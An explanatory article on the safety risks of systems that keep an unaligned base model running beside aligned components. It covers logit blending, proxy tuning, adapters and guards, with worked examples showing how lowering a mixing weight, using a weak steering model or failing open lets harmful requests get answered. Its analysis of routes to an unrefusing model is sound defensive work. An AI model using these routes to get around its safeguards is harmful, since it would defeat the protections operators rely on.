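# Risks of AI systems that keep an unaligned base model reachable at runtime

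## What does it mean for an unaligned model to stay reachable?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as *base models*, which developers have trained only to predict text. The developers then train the model further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which makes it an *aligned model*. They usually deploy only the aligned model and keep the base model in storage. Some systems instead keep the base model, or a less restricted version of the aligned model, running alongside the components meant to control it. Such a system may blend the outputs of two models, steer a large base model with a small aligned one, let two models take turns, hold the safety training in a removable file, or put a filter in front of a model that would otherwise comply. Designers have sensible reasons for each of these choices, mostly cost and output quality, but safety then depends on how the parts fit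 together, because at least one model in the running system does not reliably refuse harmful requests.

### From text predictor to assistant

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities, giving a token i with logit z_i the probability exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

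A *refusal* is a reply that declines the request, and the model produces it token by token like any other reply. In an invented example with only three possible tokens, a base model responds to a harmful request by giving "Sure" a logit of 2, "The" a logit of 1 and "Sorry" a logit of 0, which softmax turns into 67%, 24% and 9%. If training raises the logit of "Sorry" from 0 to 3 and leaves the other two unchanged, "Sorry" rises to 67% and "Sure" drops to 24%. The compliant opening is now less likely, but training has deleted nothing, and whatever the model would have written after that opening is still available. Real training changes the logits much more than this and affects far more than one token, but the same principle holds.

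Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the best-known account of how a base model becomes an assistant. Predicting the next token of a web page, they pointed out, is a different goal from following instructions "helpfully and safely". They took GPT-3, then OpenAI's base model, through three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations (*supervised fine-tuning*).
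2. Contractors ranked competing outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored well with the reward model.

The reinforcement learning penalised the model at each token for drifting from the supervised model's probabilities. The penalty keeps the model from over-optimising for the reward and, by design, holds the finished model close to its starting point. Even so, behaviour changed so much that the contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

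The training prioritized helpfulness even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. A model can be trained to follow instructions without being trained to refuse harmful ones.

### What alignment training leaves in place

An aligned model acquired most of its knowledge as a base model. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version, token by token. The chat model answered 1,000 queries, always choosing its top-scoring token, and the researchers checked how the base model ranked that token at each position. The base model also ranked it first at 77.7% of positions, and in its top three at 92.2%. Disagreements clustered early in the reply and were mostly over words of style and caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". The models mostly agreed on words that carried facts.

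Base models still made poor assistants when given only a question. They repeated it or invented more questions. But with a system prompt and three worked examples, strong base models matched their tuned versions on the test set that Lin and colleagues built, so their poor handling of bare questions is weak protection.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared where models hold facts before and after alignment training. They gave a model a true statement, such as "Seattle is in the United States", and recorded its internal state at every layer and token. Then they gave it a matching false statement and swapped in one recorded state at a time. The locations where a swap pushed the model's verdict from false towards true are the ones that hold the fact. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of these locations in the base and aligned models correlated at 0.98 or higher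 on all seven sets of statements. The pattern of internal activity for telling true from false also hardly changed, but the "refusal direction", the pattern that governs whether a model declines, differed clearly between the base and aligned models.

A model can also retain knowledge that it refuses to give. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Across three stages of alignment training, OLMo-32B's refusal rate on the 29 most sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36%. The accuracy of the answers it did give, measured against real survey responses on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. Across the models, the distribution of answers a model held when it refused was on average slightly closer to the human data than the answers it gave freely. That average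 gap disappeared on a wider set of 222 questions, so the effect may be confined to topics that safety training targets. The questions were also about social attitudes, so applying the result to dangerous technical knowledge is plausible but an extrapolation.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, warns that these findings come from selected models and settings and do not establish that training after the base stage affects only style. The token percentages can also mislead, because a single early token may decide whether a reply becomes a refusal or a set of instructions. Two models can agree at three quarters of positions even when one refuses a harmful request and the other complies.

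Base models also refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three small base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful instructions, compared with 90% for their chat versions. One likely reason is that refusals are common in the text these models learned from. *SafeEvo* (2026) locates refusal circuits, the parts of a network that produce refusals, in base models and tracks how they change in Llama 3 8B during safety training. After several training steps, the circuit's similarity to the original had fallen to about 0.60, so training seems to rework something that already exists. But a component that refuses half the time provides little protection, since an attacker can rephrase the request.

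### Three kinds of reachability

A model is *reachable* when some path in the running system, intended or not, lets a person call it or lets it affect an output. A copy on a disconnected disk is not reachable. If a server uses a copy to answer requests from an internal testing tool, that copy is reachable, but only by people with access to the tool.

**Someone can call the base model directly.** A user, employee or intruder sends it text and gets its reply, with no other component in between. The operator may offer this on purpose, for example for research. It can also happen by accident, when a server loads the base model without its safety training, or when the base model in a two-model system also answers requests by itself.

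**The base model contributes to every reply.** Either its logits enter the calculation for each token, or it generates some of the tokens itself. Nobody receives its unmixed output, and how much of its behaviour remains after mixing has to be measured.

**A less restricted version sits behind a guard.** A *guard* is a separate classifier that checks requests or replies and can block or reroute them. The model behind it has some refusals or safeguards removed but, unlike an unaligned base model, it follows instructions and may be well behaved in general. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes such an arrangement: the same underlying model is available to everyone as Fable, with strong safeguards, and to vetted organisations as Mythos. A programme that gives vetted users such a version is called *trusted access*. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the level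 of misbehaviour such as deception in the earlier Mythos 5 as low, about the same as in its Claude Opus 4.8.

Evidence about one of these situations does not carry over to another, even where the weights are identical. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on ToxiGen, which prompts a model with hateful statements and checks whether it continues in the same vein. The base model produced toxic text 67.4% of the time by itself and 0.0% of the time when a small aligned model steered it. The 67.4% figure would badly overstate the risk of the steered system, but it would be a worse mistake to use the 0.0% figure as the risk of leaving the base model's server exposed. Neither figure measures how well a guard works in front of a model that has already had alignment training.

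### One word, several models

This question is harder to answer because the research literature uses the word "base" inconsistently. Lin and colleagues use it for a raw text predictor, as does *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In other fine-tuning work, "base" often means whatever model a project started from, which may be a released aligned model.

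"Reference" has a less consistent meaning. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses it for a model after supervised fine-tuning, which already follows instructions, and also calls that model "unaligned". The paper's method accepts a raw pretrained model as the reference too. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) builds on that method and uses both "reference" and "base" for the less aligned model. Results with an instruction-following reference may understate what happens with a raw pretrained one.

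"Unaligned" can also have other meanings. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses it for versions of released chat models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, that have had their refusals removed. These are less restricted versions in the sense used here. In *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), the model that needs steering is a specialist whose safety degraded during fine-tuning for a particular field.

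The label "pretrained" does not establish that a model is unaligned either. Commenters on the LessWrong post quoted the technical report for Qwen2, a family of Chinese open models, which states that the pretraining data included instruction examples. They suspected the same of the older Qwen model in the experiment. One commenter tried Pythia, a model with openly documented training data, and it refused only 13% of harmful requests. It is safest to look up the exact model rather than rely on the label. For example, "Llama-3-8B" is a base model, but "Llama-3-8B-Instruct" is not.

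### Five designs

Developers may keep an unaligned model running to avoid retraining it. According to *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025), aligning a model without retraining takes less computing, needs little or no labelled data, does less damage to what the model knows, and in many cases doesn't require access to its weights. These reasons apply to much of the table below. Adapters do require training, but only of a small set of added weights, which change the model's behaviour while the original weights stay the same.

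| Design | What stays running | Why designers want it | What does the refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | A base (or "reference") model and an aligned model, both scoring every token | Adjustable strength of alignment without retraining | The aligned model, as far as its share of the blend allows |
| Steering by a small model | A large base model, plus a small model in aligned and untuned copies | No need to train the large model or see its weights | The small aligned model |
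| Turn-taking | A base model and an aligned model, with a router that picks one for each token | More varied writing at good quality | The aligned model, on the tokens the router gives it |
| Adapters | The unchanged base weights and the added ones | Cheap training; one base model can serve many adapters | The adapter, while it is loaded |
| Guards | A less restricted model and a separate classifier | One model for both the public and vetted users | The guard, plus any refusals left in the model behind it |

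The designs differ in how much they rely on the base model. In blending, an operator sets a *mixing weight*, λ, which is the aligned model's share of the blend. A weight of 0 gives the base model alone, and 1 gives the aligned model alone. Running both models roughly doubles decoding time and memory, according to *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, so a designer needs a strong reason to want the adjustability.

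Some systems have a base model take turns with an aligned model because the base model's replies are more varied. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies to each prompt from Llama 3 8B, the base model's replies fell into 8.13 distinct groups by meaning on average, against 2.58 for the aligned model. The base model scored lower on an automatic measure of quality, at 1.28 against 7.62. Removing the base model from such a system would remove the variety it was built to provide.

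The last column of the table matters most when something breaks. A safety component *fails closed* if the system stops answering when the component breaks, and *fails open* if the system keeps answering without it. If an adapter doesn't load and the server responds anyway, users get the base model. If a steered system loses its small models and keeps generating, it becomes the bare Llama 2 of the toxicity test. A guard that times out can fail open or closed, because engineers who fear outages will let the request through and engineers who fear misuse will hold it. The mathematics of these designs doesn't determine which happens, so someone has to decide it in the code. A default that nobody examined may well be to fail open, since that keeps the service up.

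### How this differs from jailbreaking

*Jailbreaking* usually means wording a request so that an aligned model complies despite its refusal training. The attacker only needs to be able to send the model text. With the designs above, an attacker can instead target a component that has no refusal training, or try to weaken the component that provides the refusals. That usually requires a different kind of access, such as control over a setting the operator exposed, influence over which adapter the server loads, a vetted user's credentials, or a foothold on the internal network.

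Jailbreaking a model and reaching an unaligned one are harder to tell apart when a classifier screens requests. Attackers can also get past a classifier through wording, and Anthropic uses "jailbreaking" for attempts to bypass its safeguards of any kind. The difference is that a fully aligned model behind the classifier can still refuse the request, whereas a less restricted version may simply answer it.

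The remedies also differ. More refusal training makes an aligned model harder to jailbreak, but it does nothing about a base model reachable through an open port. The fix there is to close the port or remove the model from the machine.

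## What happens when a base model and an aligned model are blended?

A blend of a base model and an aligned model refuses less reliably than the aligned model alone. The size of the drop depends on the mixing weight λ and on how firmly the aligned model refuses. The best-known blending method is *decoding-time realignment*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* to reduce the number of training runs. Developers who align a model with reinforcement learning penalise it for drifting from its starting point, and they normally choose the strength of that penalty by training several models with different penalties and comparing them. Decoding-time realignment needs only one of those models and imitates the others by mixing that model's logits with the starting model's at every token.

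### From a training penalty to a mixing weight

Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model π gives to a whole reply y after a prompt x. Alignment training looks for the model that maximises

average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, the one training starts from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the replies that π produces. It is zero when the two models match and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. If β is too high, the model hardly changes, and if it is too low, training increases reward but makes the replies less sensible. The blending rule follows in four steps.

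1. **Solve for the best model.** The objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β), where π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) and Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π_β: the reference model, with each reply made more or less likely according to its reward.
2. **Change the penalty.** Replacing β with β/λ turns the factor exp(r/β) into exp(r/β)^λ.
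3. **Remove the reward.** Step 1 rearranges to exp(r/β) = Z(x) · π_β / π_ref. Substituting this into step 2 gives a model proportional to π_ref^(1−λ) · π_β^λ, because Z(x)^λ is the same for every reply and cancels. This is a *geometric mixture* of the two models.
4. **Apply the mixture one token at a time.** Nobody can sum over all possible replies, so the method mixes next-token probabilities instead. A logit differs from the logarithm of a probability only by a constant that all tokens share, so the mixture becomes softmax[λ · aligned logits + (1−λ) · reference logits].

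Values of λ above 1 correspond to a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

The fourth step is an approximation. The exact mixture divides by one total for all replies, but the per-token rule divides by a new total at each position. For λ between 0 and 1, that total is 1 where the two models give the same probabilities and smaller where they differ, so the per-token rule gives extra weight to replies that include positions where they differ. Base and aligned models differ sharply on harmful requests, so the approximation may be worse there than on ordinary tasks.

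The reference model in the paper is usually a supervised fine-tuned model. If it is a raw pretrained model instead, the "reward" mathematically represents every change between pretraining and the finished assistant, so lowering λ weakens instruction-following as well as refusals.

### How well the blend imitates retraining

Liu and colleagues compared their blends with models retrained with each penalty. In a toy task that rewarded summaries of a set length, the blends and the retrained models produced summaries of similar length and earned similar rewards. In a more realistic task, a small model summarised Reddit posts at six values of λ from 0.5 to 10, and Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The blends' win rates tracked those of the retrained models, and both showed that the original penalty had been too strong. They also measured how often each model preferred the same summary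 as people did, and on this measure the gap between the blends and the retrained models widened as λ rose above 1.

The same mathematics works for image generators. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applied the mixture at each step in which a diffusion model removes noise from an image. Over 15 comparisons with λ between 0 and 1, the blends' scores on a measure of human preference differed from the retrained models' scores by 0.00036 on average, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation. As λ rose above 1, image quality eventually fell.

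Language models' output also deteriorates at high λ, so an operator can't simply turn λ up to be safe. When Liu and colleagues had PaLM 2 rewrite lists of arguments as prose, the output at λ = 0.011 contained invented claims, the output at λ = 2 kept to the list, and the output at λ = 5 copied the list word for word and included stray characters.

In the paper's best-known example, Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, is asked how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 1 the model advises strongly against it and warns of legal consequences. At λ = 1/6 it says it doesn't condone crime but gives a general overview anyway, and at λ = 0 it lists steps. At λ = 10 it refuses in broken English. This one prompt shows the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size, and the paper's quantitative tests don't count harmful answers.

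### A worked example with two first tokens

As a simplified example, suppose a reply to a harmful request can begin with only two tokens, one that leads to compliance and one that leads to refusal. The base model picks the compliant token with probability 0.90 and the aligned model with probability 0.001. An even blend gives the compliant token a weight of √(0.90 × 0.001) = 0.030 and the refusing token a weight of √(0.10 × 0.999) = 0.316. The blend therefore complies with probability 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.316), or 8.7%.

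| λ | Chance of compliance in one try | Chance of at least one compliance in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (aligned model) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 99.9% |
| 0 (base model) | 90% | nearly 100% |

The last column assumes independent tries, so for λ = 0.5 it is 1 − (1 − 0.087)^10. An operator who tests each harmful prompt once would see the even blend refuse more than 90% of them and might approve it, but a user who uses "regenerate" to try the same prompt ten times would more likely than not get an answer.

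In the table, compliance rises without a sudden jump as λ falls. Each cut of 0.1 in λ multiplies the odds of compliance by about 2.5, whatever the starting point. The blend complies less often than a plain average of the two probabilities, which would comply 45% of the time at λ = 0.5, because a geometric mixture gives great weight to a model that is nearly certain. That protection weakens when the aligned model is less certain. If the aligned model complied with 5% of tries instead of 0.1%, the even blend would comply with 41%. Blending therefore does the most damage on requests that the aligned model already handled poorly.

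The simplification leaves out several things:

- **Other openings.** Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and the two models may favour different compliant openings. A token gets a high score in the blend only if neither model rates it very low, so the totals for "comply" and "refuse" don't combine as neatly as two single tokens do. A raw base model may also do something else entirely, such as adding more questions.
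- **The rest of the reply.** The blend chooses every later token too. A compliant opening can turn into a refusal, and a refusal can turn into compliance, as in the credit-card reply at λ = 1/6.
- **Sampling settings.** Many systems discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. If a server keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach 95%, the compliant token in the example disappears at any λ above about 0.56. If it always takes the top token, the reply flips from refusal to compliance at λ = 0.24.
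- **Different requests.** The probabilities are invented, and real ones vary with the request and its wording. Compliance also doesn't guarantee a correct or useful answer.

*First Token Matters* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, tests a repair that adds a refusal signal to the model's internal state only at the first generated token.

### Blending weights instead of logits

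An operator can also average the two models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is called *weight interpolation*, and the combined model is θ_base + λ(θ_aligned − θ_base), where θ stands for all the weights. The result is a single model that runs at normal speed, while blending logits takes twice the computation. But weights act through many layers of non-linear calculation, so the steady relation between λ and the odds of compliance no longer holds. When Liu and colleagues tried weight interpolation on Zephyr-7B, it worked but performed worse than blending logits.

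Weight interpolation also changes which models are reachable. A server that runs one merged model at a fixed λ doesn't need the base model's weights, but one that recalculates the merge on request has to keep both the base and aligned weights.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence on how safety changes between a base model and its aligned version, in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved in steps from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model to its chat version and gave each intermediate model 80 harmful requests. The chat model had a far lower attack success rate than the base model, and the models near it were just as safe. The team had half expected safety to fall sharply close to the chat model, because a little fine-tuning can destroy a model's refusals.

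They then changed the weights of four aligned models in random directions. Each model stayed safe within a region around its original weights, which they named the *safety basin*, and safety dropped abruptly outside it. Scores on knowledge and mathematics questions declined more gradually, so over some range of changes a model no longer refused harmful requests but still wrote fluently. In one published sample, an altered Llama 2 solved an arithmetic problem and also began a guide to creating computer viruses. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter one.

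The step comes from the random directions, not from the path between the base and aligned models. On that path, the paper describes a flat stretch near the aligned model and a much less safe base model. The main tests counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, so when the base model repeated safety instructions from its prompt, its safety score was too high. The basin also appeared with a classifier as judge and with a second set of requests. The team also made each model's output deterministic, which may account for some of the steepness. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the rate of unsafe replies can vary smoothly with the weights, though possibly very fast, when a system samples its tokens, but that outputs jump when it always takes the top token and two logits cross.

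Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found that safety largely survived changes to a model's weights along the line joining the base and aligned models, but fell quickly with changes at right angles to it. They call this a "narrow safety basin". The line must leave the basin before it reaches the base model, which has no safeguards. They also found that fine-tuning on harmful data moved Llama 2 almost exactly at right angles to the line, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. A model that loses its refusals through fine-tuning is therefore not moving back towards its base model, and the speed of that loss is a poor guide to what happens as λ falls.

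Related dials behave in different ways:

- *Safety at One Shot* (2026) adds a safety correction to the weights of a Llama 2 chat model that fine-tuning had damaged. Attack success stayed fairly high until the correction reached 0.8 of its full strength and then dropped sharply to near zero. Above 1.2, the model began to refuse harmless requests.
- *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) changes the internal activity of models that read images, and leaves their weights alone. Refusals there typically rose and fell smoothly with the strength of the change.
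- Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, scaled the weight change between an instruction-following model and its safety-trained version. The scaling mainly affected behaviour on unsafe inputs, and going past full strength made a weak form of safety training more resistant to jailbreaks. Much of this work used small models and artificial data.

As interpolation moves the weights away from the aligned model, behavior probably stays close to that model's at first, then becomes less aligned, perhaps steeply, at a point that varies from model to model. A good test result at λ = 0.9 would then be weak evidence about behavior at λ = 0.7. In the worked example of logit blending, every reduction in λ makes behavior less aligned.

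### A dial inside one model

Two designs from 2025 avoid loading a second model. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) copy a model's bottom layer, set parts of the copy to zero so that it passes its input through unchanged, and insert it below the original layers. They train only the added layer, on examples of preferred and rejected answers. When the model runs, one route takes the input through the added layer and another skips it. Both routes continue through the remaining layers, and the two resulting sets of logits are blended using λ.

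*Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, which has the same lead author, develops this design. Blending the routes any earlier tends to damage the output, sometimes so badly that the model produces endless exclamation marks. Because both routes run to the end, the model's working memory of the conversation doubles in size and the server handles fewer requests.

Sharing the weights saves memory, but bypassing the added layer still runs the complete, less aligned model. In these experiments, that model had undergone supervised fine-tuning, so it followed instructions and might be more useful than a raw text predictor to someone seeking harmful help.

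Zhu and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 show why a designer might want the dial:

| λ | Win rate on Arena-Hard (hard user requests) | Second-turn score on MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.01 | 82.2% | 56.4% |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 7.53 | 77.8% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 6.70 | 72.7% | 58.4% |
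| 1.5 | 50.8% | 5.94 | 69.0% | 59.6% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 5.58 | 65.5% | 61.1% |

No setting of λ is best on every benchmark, and the pattern differs between models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, did slightly better at mathematics at λ = 1 than at λ = 0. *Flexible Realignment* reports the same dialogue scores, so the two papers provide only one set of evidence on this point. None of these benchmarks measures refusal of harmful requests.

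Because second-turn scores were low, Zhu and colleagues tried a different λ for each turn. When the first turn used λ = 1, the best of the four second-turn settings they tried was λ = 0, which scored 7.61, compared with 6.70 for λ = 1. A designer who optimised only for conversation quality could therefore end up with a system that answers the first message with the aligned route and the next with the unaligned one, and a safety test that sent only single messages would not detect the switch.

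*Flexible Realignment* also describes a dial between long and short reasoning. Reasoning length changed mostly around λ = 0.5, so a formula that is smooth at each token can still have most of its effect in a small part of the range. Some negative values of λ made the model reason for longer and more accurately. On a safety dial, a negative value would push the model past the base model, further from its alignment training. The two-token blend complies 99.9% of the time at λ = −0.5, compared with 90% for the base model.

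### The case for an adjustable λ

Blending saves training time because developers can try a dozen strengths of alignment without repeating a training run for each. *Flexible Realignment* estimates that replicating one reinforcement-learning run on a model of only 1.5 billion parameters takes 70,000 hours or more on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip.

Weaker alignment can also restore skills. Zephyr-7B scored 36.5% on GSM8K before preference training and 12.7% after it. Results from its blends suggested that λ = 0.5 would reduce conversational quality only slightly, so Liu and colleagues retrained it at the matching penalty. The new model scored 30.0% on GSM8K, and its conversation score fell only from 7.37 to 7.23. However, these figures come from one retrained model, and a retrained model can run without the reference model.

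The argument from needless refusals is plausible but less well supported. *Safety at One Shot* found that correcting a model too strongly makes it refuse harmless requests, and *When Safety Overrides Vision* recovered some answers by suppressing refusal. Neither paper tested a blend of a base and an aligned model. A convincing test would count both needless refusals and harmful answers at each value of λ, because lowering λ should reduce the needless refusals but increase the harmful answers.

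Zhu and colleagues also argue that the right strength of alignment depends on culture, ethics and personal preference. This argument is persuasive for tone or length but much weaker for dangerous requests, where the people at risk are often not the user. A single λ controls all of these together.

### Who sets λ

Zhu and colleagues would like users to adjust λ as they now adjust temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. If the allowed range includes 0, any user can select the less aligned model without an attack. A minimum λ helps only to the extent that the model is safe at that value under repeated tries, and in the worked example a minimum of 0.5 would be too low. The server has to enforce the range, reject negative numbers and apply the limits on every turn. It also has to keep both models' logits private, because anyone who can read both sets can compute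 a blend at any λ.

Liu and colleagues suggest adjusting λ for individual users, prompts or tasks, and a business might sell different alignment strengths to different customers. Anyone who can edit the configuration can then reach the less aligned model. Someone using a stolen administrator account, or an administrator making an ordinary mistake, could lower λ for everyone who uses a customer's product. In many programming languages an unset number defaults to 0, which here means the base model. It would be safer for a missing value to stop the service or select λ = 1. The operator also has to test every strength it sells, because results at one value don't carry over to another.

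Fixing the blending strength λ in the code prevents users and customers from changing it, but people who can edit the code still can. The base model still runs on the server, where someone may find a way to call it directly. A fixed λ also removes the main reason to blend at runtime, which is being able to adjust the strength. The operator could instead merge the weights once or train one model to imitate the blend. Liu and colleagues recommend using blends to find a promising strength and then retraining at that strength, after which the server needs only the retrained model.

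## Can a small aligned model keep a large base model safe?

A small aligned model can make a large base model refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, but the protection weakens on requests that the small model handles badly. The main method is *proxy tuning*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. Unlike blending, which needs an aligned version of the large model, proxy tuning applies to the large model the effect that alignment training had on a model that may be a tenth of its size.

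### How proxy tuning works

The system runs three models on the same text: a large base model, a small aligned model, and the small model's *untuned twin*, which is the small model as it was before alignment training. It produces each token in four steps:

1. All three models score every token in the vocabulary.
2. The system subtracts the twin's logits from the small aligned model's logits. The result is the *offset*, which records how alignment training changed the small model's score for each token.
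3. The system adds the offset to the large base model's logits.
4. Softmax turns the sums into probabilities, and the system draws a token and adds it to the text that all three models read next.

The rule is softmax[large base + (small aligned − small untuned)]. Regrouping the sum gives small aligned + (large base − small untuned), which describes a small aligned model plus the benefit of larger pretraining. If the large base model and the small untuned model give identical probabilities, the system behaves exactly like the small aligned model.

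Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use the same sum under the name *emulated fine-tuning*. They write it in log-probabilities, which gives the same result. As in the derivation of blending, the ratio between an aligned model's probabilities and its base model's serves as a measure of reward. Taking that reward from small models and applying it to a large one gives

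π(y|x) ∝ π_large base(y|x) · π_small aligned(y|x) / π_small base(y|x)

As with blending, applying this one token at a time is an approximation. Mitchell and colleagues tried to separate what pretraining and fine-tuning contribute, and found that in the Llama and Falcon families, scaling up pretraining mostly improved factual accuracy, while scaling up fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. A large base model steered by a small aligned one may therefore gain more in knowledge than in judgement.

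Both methods descend from *expert/anti-expert decoding*. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) trained a small expert model on non-toxic comments and a small anti-expert on toxic ones, then added the difference between their logits to a base model's logits. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 52% to 13%. Experts built on the smallest GPT-2 did just as well, at 12%. *Contrastive decoding* also subtracts a small model's scores from a large one's, but to improve the quality of the text. It uses no aligned model, so any refusals come from the large model itself.

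| Method | Starts with | Adds | Subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert/anti-expert decoding | Large base model | Small model trained on wanted text, times a strength α | Small model trained on unwanted text, times α |
| Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning | Large base model | Small aligned model | The same small model before alignment training |
| Contrastive decoding | Large model | Nothing | Small model, times a constant |

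The subtracted model also runs alongside the base model, and it may be more harmful. Proxy tuning subtracts an ordinary small base model, but other methods subtract an anti-expert, a model trained to produce toxic text. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes SafeInfer, a defence that fine-tunes a model towards harmful responses and uses it during decoding. An operator who adopts such a design has to protect the harmful model as well as the base model.

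### A worked example

Suppose again that a reply to a harmful request can open only by complying or refusing. The large base model gives complying a logit of 4 and refusing a logit of 1, so it complies 95% of the time. The untuned twin gives them 3 and 0, and the small aligned model gives them 0 and 4. The offset is therefore −3 for complying and +4 for refusing. Adding it to the large model's logits gives 1 and 5, and compliance falls to 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 1.8%.

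The small model may fail to detect a hazard in a request, perhaps because the danger lies in a technical detail. If alignment training left the small model's scores for that request unchanged, the offset is zero and the large model complies about 95% of the time. The offset may even favour answering if the request looks harmless, because alignment training also makes models more helpful. An offset of +1 for complying and −1 for refusing raises compliance to 99.3%.

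The offset can be too small even when the small aligned model refuses reliably. If its untuned twin complied only 1.8% of the time and training reduced that to 0.7%, the offset would carry only that small change, and the large model would still comply 88% of the time. Testing the small aligned model alone is therefore not enough.

The numbers are invented, but the first token does matter this much in some real models. *GradShield* (2026) followed three chat models as fine-tuning made them refuse less and less. Refusals usually start with "I", and the gap between its logit and that of "Sure" closely tracked the attack success rate.

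The example suggests that the small model's protection is limited to roughly the requests it can understand. The large model adds some protection of its own, since base models refuse some requests without help, but these refusals are least dependable where a designer most needs the offset.

### What the 2024 tests measured

Liu and colleagues steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model using the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models. On average, this method closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and its chat version.

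| Test | 70B base | 70B base, steered by 7B | 70B chat | 7B chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen: toxic replies | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA: replies both true and informative | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 81.3% |
| AlpacaFarm: win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 23.0% |

The steered model scored 92.3% on truthfulness alone, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model, and was only one point less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct training damages.

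The toxicity result is limited evidence of safety. The 7B chat model scored 0.0% by itself, so the test contained almost nothing that the small model failed to recognise. These benchmarks also included no jailbreaks or requests for dangerous instructions. They do show that a small model can transfer behaviour it has learned well to a large one.

### Tests with weaker small models

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) provide a harder test. They took the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and steered it with aligned models of two sizes. The table gives their proxy-tuning results, as the share of replies that an automatic judge counted as safe:

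| Harmful test set | Base model alone | Steered by 0.5B | Steered by 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (direct requests) | 79.4% | 91.0% | 97.5% |
| HarmBench, standard | 47.3% | 62.3% | 88.6% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 40.3% | 53.2% | 87.1% |
| Sorry-Bench | 30.5% | 50.9% | 70.2% |
| WildJailbreak (longer, disguised requests) | 20.1% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

The 0.5B model helped most with blunt requests and hardly at all with disguised ones. On standard HarmBench, the system still answered 38% of requests harmfully when steered by the 0.5B model, compared with 11% when steered by the 7B model. But using a 7B model to steer another 7B model saves nothing, because the operator could deploy the aligned one instead. The contextual set has only 62 requests, so its figures are rough, and the judge sometimes counts a base model's incoherent text as safe.

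When Chawla and colleagues used the same two aligned models in their own method, the 0.5B model also caused more needless refusals. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the refusal rate was 63% with the 0.5B model and 41% with the 7B model. The smaller model missed more of the harmful requests and refused more of the harmless ones, as one would expect from a model that can't tell them apart. Chawla and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model's refusals are calibrated rather than to its size, but the two models differ in both.

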